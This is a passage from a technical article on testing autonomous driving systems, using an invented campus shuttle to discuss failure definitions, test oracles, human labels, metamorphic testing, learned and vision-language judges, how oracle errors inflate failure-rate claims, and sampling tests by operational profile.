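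Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often offline and closed-loop tests disagree. They tested two publicly available steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, on 50 random scenarios generated in a driving simulator. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error over the scenario was less than 2.5°. It passed the closed-loop test if the car it steered stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The results differed in 22 scenarios for Autumn and 17 for Chauffeur, and each time the network passed offline and failed in closed loop. They repeated the comparison with 90 scenarios and a third network, Komanda, in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). The tests disagreed more often, and a network failed offline but passed in closed loop in only two cases, both on roads too short for the car to drift past the limit.

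However, these networks drove badly. In the first experiment, Autumn failed 46 of its 50 closed-loop runs and Chauffeur failed 41. An offline test that rejected every run would have agreed with the closed-loop result 92% of the time for Autumn and 82% for Chauffeur. With so few successful runs, the experiment also had little chance of finding a network that failed offline but drove well.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, suspected that the method of comparison had caused much of the disagreement. An average over a whole run includes the time when the car was driving well, which can hide large errors just before it leaves the lane. The "correct" steering angles also came from the simulator's autopilot, which took a different path and so had different camera images. Stocco and colleagues trained Autumn and Chauffeur to steer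 both a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of the car. They caused failures by corrupting the camera images with effects such as fog and blur. For each failed run, they examined only the three seconds before the car left the track, and took the correct angle from the most similar image in their recordings of human driving.

| Share of runs where offline and closed-loop results disagree | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
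|---|---|---|---|
| Ul Haq and colleagues, 50 simulated scenarios | 44% | 34% | – |
| The same researchers, 90 simulated scenarios | 46% | 63% | 60% |
| Stocco and colleagues, simulated car | 6% | 0% | – |
| Stocco and colleagues, small physical car | 17% | 14% | – |

When Stocco and colleagues went back to averaging over whole runs, the offline test again missed many of the failures. Most of the remaining disagreements on the physical car were false alarms, in which the network drove differently from the human. On one straight, for example, the human was correcting the car's path after taking a bend too fast, while the network steered almost straight ahead. This difference counted as a large error but did no harm.

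The replication shows that large offline errors usually precede a failure. But testers can find the last three seconds before a failure only after a closed-loop run has failed, so the method helps to diagnose known failures and cannot replace the runs that reveal them. Later work on the planning module, which chooses a driving system's path and speed, has the same limit because it also requires full simulations first. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages between modules during full simulations and used them to test the planning module alone. These tests detected the same 658 collision failures as the full simulations and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%.

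### A failure definition for the shuttle

The shuttle's definition starts from its stopping distance. For speed *v*, reaction delay *t* and deceleration *a*, this is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

At 5.6 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 3 m/s² on a wet road, the shuttle needs 2.8 + 5.1 = 7.9 metres. Adding a metre of clearance and rounding up gives 9 metres. The team could then write:

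- **Encounter:** a person is in the strip of road that the shuttle is about to cover, and was at least 9 metres ahead on entering it or coming into view.
- **Braking failure:** during an encounter, the shuttle comes within 1 metre of the person while still moving, or would have done so if the person had not moved away.
- **Needless braking:** the shuttle slows by more than 2.5 m/s² when no person, vehicle or object is in its path or about to enter it. This must happen less than once per 500 kilometres.

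The part about people moving away matters because the target already assumes that most people will step aside. If the team left out the cases where people got out of the way, it would count far fewer failures, and each would be much more likely to involve an injury. The team can use the shuttle's recorded speed, braking and distance to work out what would have happened if they had stayed put.

Without a limit on needless braking, a shuttle that stopped for every shadow would easily meet the braking target. Showing with 95% confidence that the shuttle meets this limit takes about 1,500 kilometres without a needless stop, by the 3/*p* rule. The team has to test both claims on the same software with the same detection threshold, because lowering the threshold reduces missed people but increases needless stops.

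### Unavoidable collisions, shared fault and alarming driving

At full speed, the shuttle cannot stop in time if someone steps out from behind a parked van 4 metres ahead. The definition excludes such a collision from the braking claim because the person was less than 9 metres away. But driving fast past parked vans leads to more of these collisions, and none of them would count as failures. The team should record them separately and check whether the shuttle braked as early and as hard as it could, and whether it was going too fast for what its sensors could detect.

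Engineers can calculate which situations a vehicle could still handle. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, reviewed testing methods with 21 practitioners at a car company. One method, CCTest, uses braking distance and acceleration to find the hardest of these situations, then tests the driving system in them. The practitioners rated it highly because differences between systems show most clearly near the limit. Another method trains a simulated pedestrian to cause collisions. Without a similar calculation, testers cannot tell which of those collisions a better system would have avoided.

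Research benchmarks often take fault into account. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving that penalises a planned path only for collisions that would be the car's fault. Its extended version also drops the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke it too. This may be fair for ranking driving systems, but it does not suit the shuttle's claim. An emergency brake is there partly to protect people who walk into the road while looking at their phones, so the shuttle's failure count should ignore fault.

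Benchmark designers also decide how much each kind of bad driving matters. In the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, a route's score is the share completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Wang and colleagues list factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for driving too slowly. Under one version of the rules, slow-driving penalties accumulate, so a car that completes a route but is penalised twice for driving slowly scores 0.49, less than the 0.50 it would score if its only infraction were hitting a pedestrian.

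The shuttle's operator, the campus and the regulator should agree on what counts as a failure before testing starts, and someone outside the development team should apply those rules. If the team can dismiss one failure as unavoidable after seeing it, a shuttle whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 20% chance of passing the 29,956-encounter test instead of 5%.

Driving can also be alarming without breaking any of these rules. A shuttle that always brakes at the last moment and stops just over a metre short of people has no braking failures, but people would feel unsafe walking in front of it. Connected Places Catapult's *Implementing and evaluating safety metrics for CAVs*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, considers neither collisions nor time-to-collision (the time left before two road users would collide) adequate as the only measure of safety. *DriveFuzz* (2022),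 a tool that searches for faults in driving systems, also counts hard braking, hard acceleration and hard turns, and records the smallest distance to other road users. Some car insurers already use counts of hard braking and turning to set premiums for human drivers.

### Driving-quality measures with thresholds

The system-level oracle in Tonella's 2023 keynote combines several measures of driving quality, each with its own threshold. It accepts a stretch of driving *x* only if every measure stays within its threshold:

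O(x) = m₁(x) ≤ t₁ ∧ … ∧ mₙ(x) ≤ tₙ

Here *mᵢ* is a measure, *tᵢ* is its threshold and ∧ means "and". For a measure where lower values are worse, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the inequality is reversed.

The method for setting the thresholds comes from Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*. Testers first run a model that drives well and verify that its runs are good. They then set each threshold at the worst value its measure reached in those runs, which makes the threshold as strict as it can be without rejecting a good run. Finally, they run mutants, which are deliberately worsened copies of the model, to see how many the oracle catches.

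An invented example for the shuttle has two encounters and one mutant:

| Run | Delay before braking (s) | Peak deceleration (m/s²) | Sideways drift (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, encounter A | 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Good model, encounter B | 0.40 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Mutant, encounter A | 0.90 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Mutant, encounter B | 0.35 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The thresholds are 0.40 s, 3.1 m/s² and 0.3 m. The oracle catches the mutant in encounter A, because of its delay and deceleration, but accepts it in encounter B. If the team were willing to reject one good run, it could set the thresholds without the good model's run in B. The thresholds would then fall to 0.30 s, 2.4 m/s² and 0.2 m, and the oracle would catch the mutant in both encounters. With many runs and measures, there are too many combinations to try by hand. Jahangirova and colleagues used a program called a constraint solver to search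 for the thresholds that raised the most alarms on mutants while rejecting only a chosen share of good driving.

They took their measures from research on human drivers, such as studies of people who were tired or on the phone. They found 126 measures in 281 papers and kept 26 that suited their simulator. The simulator had no pedestrians, so they left out distance to a pedestrian, which would be one of the most useful measures for the shuttle. They then asked 63 licensed drivers to rate short videos of simulated driving from 1 to 5. Twenty-five of the measures correlated with the ratings on at least one of three tracks. The strongest correlation overall was −0.64, for the car's average distance from the centre of the lane. But agreement among the raters was only "fair" on most questionnaires, so a panel judging whether the shuttle's driving is alarming would probably disagree too.

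To test the oracle, Jahangirova and colleagues set thresholds using one steering network, DAVE-2, and applied them to Chauffeur and 33 of its mutants. They had already removed mutants that crashed or crossed a line, because these were easy to catch. Some of the results were:

| Number of measures | Good driving rejected when setting thresholds (DAVE-2) | Good driving rejected in the test (Chauffeur) | Mutants caught |
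|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 of 33 |
| 2 | 11% | 7% | 33 of 33 |
| 5 | 7% | 0% | 21 of 33 |
| 7 | 4% | 0% | 24 of 33 |
| 7 | 0% | 39% | 33 of 33 |

Two measures caught every mutant with 7% false alarms, but the two figures are counted differently. A mutant counted as caught if it raised an alarm on any stretch of the track, while the 7% is the share of stretches on which the original Chauffeur raised one. By the rule applied to mutants, the oracle would have rejected the original as well. Catching 24 of 33 mutants with no false alarms is the more convincing result, though it is the best of 28 combinations and the researchers chose it after seeing how each performed on Chauffeur.

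The last row shows that thresholds may not transfer between networks. A set of thresholds that accepted all of DAVE-2's good driving rejected 39% of Chauffeur's. The shuttle team might therefore reset the thresholds for each new version of its software, but then the standard could drop as the driving got worse, so someone would have to verify the reference runs each time.

A run that crosses a threshold was worse on some measure than the verified good runs, but it may not have broken any requirement. The oracle is therefore better for comparing versions and giving early warning than for counting braking failures. The approach is still in use. Jahangirova presented it in a later keynote, *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) evaluates a driving model by its collision rate, its route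 completion, and how smoothly it steers and changes speed.

### End-to-end driving models

The shuttle is modular, with a detector that detects people and separate software that decides when to brake. An end-to-end model uses one network to turn sensor data directly into driving actions or a planned path, so it may have no "person detected" signal to check. If the shuttle used such a model, the team could not set separate failure targets for detection and decision-making. They also could not easily tell whether the shuttle had stopped because of a person or a shadow beside them.

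Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and found that both kinds of system lack comprehensive testing criteria. In the study by Song and colleagues, five practitioners rated 12 open questions about testing. The two questions rated highest, both at 4.4 out of 5, were how end-to-end designs change testing and how to argue that testing them is complete. Of the 17 relevant papers the researchers found, 16 were about generating dangerous scenarios and only one was about completeness.

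Developers often test end-to-end models offline by measuring how far the planned path is from the one a human driver took. Wang and colleagues compared this error with closed-loop driving scores for seven models and found a weak correlation (−0.36) that was not statistically significant. The model with the smallest error, UniAD, had the second-lowest driving score. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports a similar mismatch among five models, although the one with the largest error also drove worst. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes such mismatches partly to the recordings, which contain only situations the human driver got into and road users who cannot react to the model. The comparison can also penalise a path that differs from the human's but is just as safe.

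NAVSIM's score, which checks the planned path for collisions, progress and other qualities, matched closed-loop rankings much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. But its collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. SafeDrive, the model with the best safety results, came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the scoring rules used for this comparison report slow driving separately. Whatever the explanation, a high driving score is weak evidence of a low collision rate.

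Practitioners in Song and colleagues' study had seen systems partly or entirely miss pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background. The team could find this error in the detector's output if the shuttle were modular, but with an end-to-end model it might notice only that the shuttle braked late or not at all. The definition of a braking failure would still work, because it depends only on positions, speeds and braking. To apply it, the team needs an independent record of where the person was. A simulator provides this automatically, but a road test usually does not.

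## Judging behaviour when no correct answer is known

The team can tell that the hypothetical shuttle failed to brake for someone only if they know that person was there. On a real campus road, the shuttle's own record of who was present comes from the detector under test, so it omits anyone the detector missed.

Manino, in *A Tale of Two Oracles*, describes the difficulty as a paradox. If an oracle gave the right answer for every possible input, developers could use it in place of the learned system. In practice, an oracle can be too slow or too expensive to drive a shuttle and still be useful for testing one. The shuttle has to react within about half a second, but someone reviewing a video can replay it and look at later images, after a dim figure has stepped into the light.

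Some driving decisions have no single correct answer, even in a simulator. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for tracing a driving system's failures to one of its modules, checks the perception module against the true positions of objects in the simulator. For the planning module, many paths and speeds would be acceptable, so the researchers chose immediate braking as the correct answer. That works for studying collisions, but a planner that steered safely round a parked van would also differ from the chosen answer.

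### Human labels

Human labellers draw a box around each person in an image, or watch a recorded encounter and decide whether the shuttle braked in time. Much of the work is finding the encounters. Reviewers cannot just check the moments when the shuttle detected a person, because in the worst failures it detected nobody. At four encounters an hour, 29,956 encounters take about 7,500 hours of driving, and a person or a program has to search all of the recordings.

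Labels also contain errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a recheck of the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used set of street images recorded from a car. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether a box contained a pedestrian, and the researchers turned the answers into a probability for each box. With a threshold of 0.5, they counted 1,567 pedestrians, compared with 896 in the original labels. The number of errors they found ranged from 4% to 76% of the original count, depending on the threshold and the minimum pedestrian size they included.

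*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) divides labelling errors into missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong categories, and finds that most of the errors in KITTI involve small objects. People who look small in a street image are usually far away, and a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h does not need to brake for someone 80 metres ahead. A team testing such a shuttle could therefore concentrate its labelling on people within about 30 metres.

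If a person's label is missing and the detector finds that person, the comparison wrongly counts a false detection. If the detector also misses the person, the comparison counts its output as correct. This second case may be common, because figures that are dark or half hidden are hard for both people and networks to detect.

Sometimes the categories themselves are faulty. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, ran four well-known networks on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. For 2,269 of the photographs (4.5%), none of the networks ranked the official label in its top five. Some of these cases were faults in the oracle. One photograph was labelled "bucket", but all four networks classified it as a baseball with high confidence. Another was labelled "kneepad", but the standard cropping had removed the knee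 pad and left a white patch. Across the whole set, the networks most often confused "laptop" and "notebook", which are separate categories in ImageNet.

More careful labelling would not separate laptops from notebooks. The shuttle team would face similar questions about people on scooters and children in pushchairs, and should write down the answers before labelling starts. If labellers mark cyclists as vehicles, for example, a count of missed pedestrians will not include the cyclists the detector misses.

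### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen introduced in 1998, checks a program's answers against each other using rules called metamorphic relations. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 1.234 can still check that the program gives the same result for 1.234 and π − 1.234, because sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*.

For the shuttle, a tester could take a camera image *x* in which the detector reports a person, add light fog with an image-editing program, and run the detector again. The relation might be:

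if the detector reports a person in *x*, it reports a person in roughly the same place in fog(*x*)

The test needs no label, and its result is only that the two answers agree or disagree:

| In the shuttle's path | Answer for clear image | Answer for foggy image | Relation | Mispredictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Person | Person | Holds | None |
| A person | Person | Nobody | Violated | Foggy image |
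| A person | Nobody | Nobody | Holds | Both images |
| A shadow | Person | Nobody | Violated | Clear image |

The third row might describe a case in which the detector misses a man in a dark coat with or without fog. The test passes because adding fog doesn't change the output. Manino therefore describes metamorphic properties as measures of internal consistency rather than correctness.

A violation may not be a failure of the shuttle either, since missing the person in one image rarely stops it from braking in time. The tester may also have added so much fog that nobody could see the person, in which case the relation should not apply. Before using the test, the team would have to decide how much fog still counts as light fog, perhaps by asking people whether they can find the person in the altered images.

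The method became popular for driving networks in 2018. DeepTest, by Tian, Pei, Jana and Ray, applied effects such as blur, rotation, rain and fog to road photographs and checked whether networks still chose similar steering angles. Small differences are normal, so the number of errors reported depended on the tolerance the researchers set. DeepRoad, published the same year, used a generative network to turn photographs into more realistic scenes of rain and snow. Both projects found many inconsistencies, but these were in individual steering angles, not in completed drives.

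Researchers still use such relations when even the simulator cannot provide the correct output. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) tested a vision network for Mars exploration. Space simulators do not produce the labelled maps that the network's output should match, so the researchers compared several ways of searching for useful test images without labels. Only the search based on geometric transformations both produced the most diverse tests and, after retraining, improved the network about as much as a search that used ground truth.

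Metamorphic tests need no labelled data and are easy to generate in large numbers. Manino and colleagues derived more than 112 million of them from about 11,000 texts. Each test checked whether the language model RoBERTa still ranked two texts in the same order of positivity after a harmless phrase was added to both. Depending on the phrase, the order changed in 5% to 10% of cases. However, the tests all reuse the same 11,000 texts, so they provide far less evidence than 112 million independent tests would.

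Violation rates are also hard to convert into failure rates. Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, note that testers of image classifiers usually start from images with known labels, so they can tell which answer is wrong. Without labels, testers can conclude from a violation only that at least one of the answers is wrong, and they cannot tell from agreement whether either answer is right.

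### Comparing several models

A team can also give the same image to several networks and treat the majority's answer as correct. This works on any image and doesn't require a label or a metamorphic relation, but the team has to train and run the extra networks.

Guerriero and colleagues tested a vote among three networks on four image collections. Depending on the network and the collection, the vote caught only 29% to 50% of the errors made by the network under test. They attribute this to the shared training data, which makes the networks likely to agree even when they are wrong. If the shuttle's training images include almost no crouching people, three detectors trained on them will probably all miss someone crouching beside a bicycle. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment also often failed on the same inputs.

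The vote was more reliable when it rejected an answer than when it accepted one. It rejected at most 5% of correct answers, and less than 1% on handwritten digits. Developers can therefore use it to find errors to examine, but it is unsuitable for counting them. In an earlier experiment from 2020, reported in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, Guerriero used a three-network vote to judge a digit classifier that was wrong about 4% of the time. The vote put the classifier's error rate at 1.5%.

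Liem and Panichella used agreement between networks to look for faulty labels. They suspected a label was wrong when all four networks confidently contradicted it. A person still had to look at the photograph, because networks trained on the same labels can share a mistake.

The shuttle team could make the comparison more independent by fitting a high-resolution laser scanner during road tests and analysing the recordings afterwards with slower software. The scanner would share fewer weaknesses with the camera, though the team would still have to measure how often both miss the same people.

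### Written rules

Some behaviour is wrong whatever the correct answer is. Guerriero's 2020 paper gives the example of a car moving faster than 0.1 km/h while its proximity alarm is on. A program can check such a rule on every second of a recording with very little computation. Guerriero expects rules like this to raise no false alarms but to miss every failure that no rule covers.

Physical limits provide more rules. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves about 5 centimetres between images at 30 images per second. If the detector reports someone in one image, nobody in the next and someone in the same place in the third, it has almost certainly made an error. This check finds intermittent errors, but not cases where the detector misses a person in every image.

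Traffic law is harder to turn into a program. A speed limit is simple to check, but a duty to give way to someone waiting at a crossing applies only if someone is waiting, and that is the fact in doubt. The law may also require drivers to choose a speed that suits the conditions without giving a number.

Even simple driving rules can penalise good driving. The extended NAVSIM score counts a lane-keeping violation when a car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to the trained human drivers in NAVSIM's own recordings and found that they broke it in about 13% of test scenes. The researchers then paired human paths with computer-generated alternatives so that one path kept to the lane and the other made more progress. The annotator, who was the paper's main author, preferred the human's path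 in 608 of 663 pairs. This is one expert's opinion, but many of the examples are easy to accept, such as moving over slightly to pass a stopped vehicle.

Guerriero's expectation of no false alarms therefore holds only if a rule has no legitimate exceptions and the data it uses are correct. For example, a shuttle that behaved correctly would fail the first rule if a proximity sensor was faulty.

### Learned judges

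An automatic judge can also learn what errors look like. The oracle surrogate that Guerriero and colleagues describe has three layers. The first contains rules written by people, and the second contains rules that a program extracts from the training images, such as "if these pixels are dark and those are light, the digit is a 1". The third looks for patterns in the network's output scores that tend to accompany errors. If an answer violates a rule in any layer, the surrogate marks it as wrong.

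They compared it with the three-network vote and with SelfChecker, which looks for disagreement between a network's internal layers and its final answer. (SelfChecker was designed to raise alarms during operation, but it can also judge tests.) The ranges below cover three networks for each image collection:

| Oracle | Errors caught, digits | Correct answers rejected, digits | Errors caught, ten ImageNet categories | Correct answers rejected, ten ImageNet categories |
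|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-network vote | 36–50% | 0.2–0.7% | 35–38% | 4–5% |
| Oracle surrogate | 76–78% | 0.8–0.9% | 78–84% | 36–46% |
| SelfChecker | 72–84% | 0.5–9.6% | 81–84% | 26–45% |

The surrogate's results depend heavily on its written rules. In the experiment, these rules sorted images into groups such as animals and non-animals, and rejected any answer from the wrong group. The oracle therefore had part of the answer in advance. Without the rules, the two automatic layers caught 71% of the errors on ImageNet but only 13% on digits.

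The surrogate still estimated overall accuracy well, because its false alarms partly offset the errors it missed. That can work for a network that is wrong 40% of the time, but not for a shuttle that fails once in 10,000 encounters, where even a low false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real failures.

More recent judges are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They need no training for the task, only a written instruction. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms picking up and placing objects. Half the attempts had succeeded. The published precision and recall imply that, depending on the task, GPT-4.1 accepted between 2% and 16% of the failed attempts but rejected 25% to 75% of the successful ones. Gemini accepted 18% to 57% of the failed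 attempts.

Both models often classified failed attempts as successes when the arm had nearly succeeded, and sometimes when it had picked up the wrong can. When grading the quality of successful attempts, they missed brief events such as a slight collision. A judge with these weaknesses would have trouble telling whether the shuttle stopped 1.1 metres from a person or 0.9. The models' stated confidence was little help, because it averaged about 98% or higher on every task and was only weakly related to whether they were right.

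Each verdict cost about 3 cents and took 7 seconds, so judging 30,000 short recordings would cost about $900. Searching all 7,500 hours of driving in five-second clips would take 5.4 million verdicts and cost about $162,000.

Newer models have since replaced both of these, but a newer model is not necessarily a good judge of driving. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, asked people whether the driving in short recordings was reasonable, and compared their answers with several automatic judges on 1,083 clips. They measured agreement by the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen reasonable clip a higher score than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so that guessing would achieve 50%:

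| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Fixed driving rules | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% |
| DriveJudge (trained model plus rules) | 78.9% |

GPT-5.4's much better result by plain accuracy, 76.7% with one choice of threshold, is no higher than a judge would get by accepting every clip, because people had judged 76.7% of the clips reasonable.

DriveJudge uses a vision-language model to decide which rules apply in a scene, and ordinary code to measure distances and check those rules. For example, when a car moves into the opposite lane to pass roadworks, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule. This division is sensible because the general models were poor at judging distances. However, the test favoured DriveJudge because the researchers had selected recordings in which human drivers scored badly under the fixed rules, and had trained DriveJudge on other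 clips from the same collection.

The wording of the prompt can also matter a great deal. In the *DriveCritic* study, GPT-5 was given a prompt based on the annotator's guidelines and matched the annotator's choice 82% of the time on pairs of paths that differed only in progress. Sun and colleagues used their own prompt and measured 55% agreement on a filtered set of *DriveCritic* pairs that were not limited to differences in progress. The sets of pairs differ, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

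Language models can write oracles as well as act as them. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies of ordinary software testing, found that 38 reported oracles too weak to detect faults and 11 reported oracles so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. According to the review, problems may not occur as often as researchers report them.

### How oracle errors change the failure-rate claim

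Calculations of failure rates usually assume that testers observe every failure, as Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1994), in *The effect of imperfect error detection on reliability assessment via life testing*, pointed out. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures that the oracle notices, and *f* the share of good encounters that it wrongly marks as failures. In *n* encounters, the expected number of alarms is

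n · [p · s + (1 − p) · f]

In 30,000 encounters, a shuttle that fails once in 10,000 will have 3 failures on average. An oracle with one false alarm per 1,000 good encounters will add about 30 false alarms. If the team counted every alarm as a failure, even a perfect shuttle would have almost no chance of passing. But people can review 33 recordings in an afternoon and discard the false alarms. Even reviewing 300 false alarms, at five minutes each, would take only about 25 hours.

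Missed failures are much harder to deal with because they are hidden among almost 30,000 accepted encounters. If the oracle notices only a share *s* of failures, a test without alarms limits *p* · *s*, and the team has to divide by *s* to get a limit on *p*. The number of encounters needed rises to

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − s · p)

With *α* = 0.05 and a target of 1 in 10,000, the effects are:

| Failures the oracle notices | Failure rate supported by 29,956 encounters with no alarm | Chance that a shuttle at the limit passes that test | Encounters needed for the original claim |
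|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 per 10,000 | 5% | 29,956 |
| 80% | 1.25 per 10,000 | 9% | about 37,400 |
| 50% | 2 per 10,000 | 22% | about 59,900 |
| 30% | 3.3 per 10,000 | 41% | about 99,900 |

An oracle as weak as the three-network vote could therefore more than triple the length of the test. The calculation also assumes that the oracle is equally likely to notice any failure. If the oracle misses everyone in dark clothing, no amount of extra testing will reveal that the shuttle hits them.

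A statistical correction is available when an oracle's error rates are known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If *r* is the share of encounters with an alarm, the corrected failure rate is

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from a smaller set of cases that people have also judged, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. The method is useful when failures are common, but much less so for the shuttle. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.001, the team would expect about 32 alarms in 30,000 encounters, and chance alone could easily produce 21 or 44. The formula gives a failure rate below zero for 21 alarms and almost 6 per 10,000 for 44. The team would also need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, since a rise from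 0.001 to 0.0011 adds as many alarms as there are real failures. Reviewing each alarm by hand avoids this problem.

The team still has to measure how many failures the oracle misses. Checking a random sample of accepted encounters is inefficient. If reviewers examined 300 and found no missed failures, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1 in 100 accepted encounters contains one. That upper limit is a hundred times the shuttle's target.

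A better method is to test the oracle on failures the team already knows about. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that test runs use the oracle without testing it, so its faults go undetected. It proposes injecting known faults to see which ones the oracle detects, which applies mutation testing to the oracle instead of the program. The shuttle team could stage encounters with a dummy while the emergency brake is switched off, then mix the recordings with ordinary ones. If the oracle detected all of 59 such failures, the team could say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of failures of that kind. The staged failures would have to resemble real ones, including people at night, in rain and partly hidden.

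The final claim has to include the chance that this measurement is wrong. The team could require 97.5% confidence for both the oracle and the shuttle, so that the two risks add up to no more than 5%. The oracle would then have to notice all of 72 staged failures, and the shuttle would have to complete about 38,800 encounters without a confirmed failure.

The oracle's error rates may also change when the detector changes. Lee and colleagues show that measured error rates can be reused on different test data, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail badly when a judge assesses a different model. In one case, a language model judging answers to biology questions was much better at telling right from wrong for one model than for another. Using the same error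 rates for both could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A retrained shuttle detector may likewise fail in new ways that the oracle is worse at detecting. The team should therefore stage new failures, based on the new detector's weaknesses, before relying on the oracle again.

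## Sampling test inputs in proportion to real use

Even with a perfect oracle, a measured failure rate is misleading if the mix of test inputs differs from that in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats but only 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures would measure 94% accuracy, while one with 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures would measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on random pictures of German cats and dogs would be 90.7%. A failure rate therefore depends on the operational profile as well as the system.

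### The same shuttle on two campuses

Suppose a new version of the invented shuttle fails to brake in 0.5 of every 10,000 encounters by day and in 5 of every 10,000 at night. If a share *q* of encounters happens at night, the overall rate per 10,000 is

0.5 · (1 − q) + 5 · q

This gives 0.95 on a campus where 10% of encounters are at night and 2.3 on a campus where 40% are. The target is fewer than 1, so only the first campus meets it. A campus meets the target if less than about 11% of its encounters are at night.

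The team has to measure the night share too. If it observed 400 encounters and 40 were at night, the true share could plausibly be between 7% and 13%, and the overall failure rate between 0.82 and 1.08. Even if the team knew the day and night failure rates exactly, it still could not tell whether the shuttle met its target. It also has to count encounters rather than hours, because a shuttle that runs until midnight may meet few people after ten.

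An acceptable average can hide an unacceptable risk to some people. Even on the first campus, someone who steps in front of the shuttle at night faces five times the target rate. Wiesbrock describes a detector that must miss no more than 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million with dark skin, so it roughly meets the requirement on average if the two groups are equal in size. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must apply to each group separately. If the shuttle team applied its target rate to night encounters separately, it would need about 30,000 failure-free night encounters.

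### Building a profile

Wiesbrock's method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the operational design domain and their properties. In the worked example, a self-driving train has to detect obstacles, and the ontology covers the weather, track, signals, stations, forests, crossing roads and other vehicles. Each property has a few classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong for wind. Choosing one class for every property produces an abstract test case.

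The modeller then estimates how often each class occurs, ignoring all other properties. Weather services publish the frequency of rain and fog, and railway institutes can say what share of lines are urban, regional, freight or high-speed. These separate frequencies are much easier to find than the frequency of every combination.

But conditions also affect each other. The modeller might specify that it never snows in warm weather, that temperatures rise towards midday or that faster lines have gentler curves, and can set how strictly each rule applies. An algorithm then looks for probabilities that follow these rules as closely as possible without changing the separate frequencies. The result is a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities for each property depend on the properties that influence it. Wiesbrock calls the whole model a probabilistically extended ontology.

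Overlooking a dependency between conditions could change whether the shuttle appears to meet its target. Suppose 10% of encounters are at night and 20% are in rain. The shuttle fails in 2 of every 10,000 encounters on dry nights, 17 on rainy nights and 0.5 by day in any weather. If rain is equally common by day and by night, the night rate is 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · 17 = 5 per 10,000 encounters, and the overall rate is 0.95. But if most evening classes take place in a wet autumn, 40% of night encounters might be in rain. The night rate is then 8 and the overall rate is 1.25, which misses the target, even though the total shares of night and rain are still 10% and 20%.

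To create a test, a program picks a type of line at random, weighted by its frequency, then picks curves that are likely on that type of line, and continues this way for the other features. The result might be a track of five sections that starts with a short left-hand curve. The program then picks exact values within each class, so a "fast" speed, defined as 50 to 150 km/h, might become 87 km/h. A simulator can turn the result into images. The shuttle team could also use these samples to plan staged encounters.

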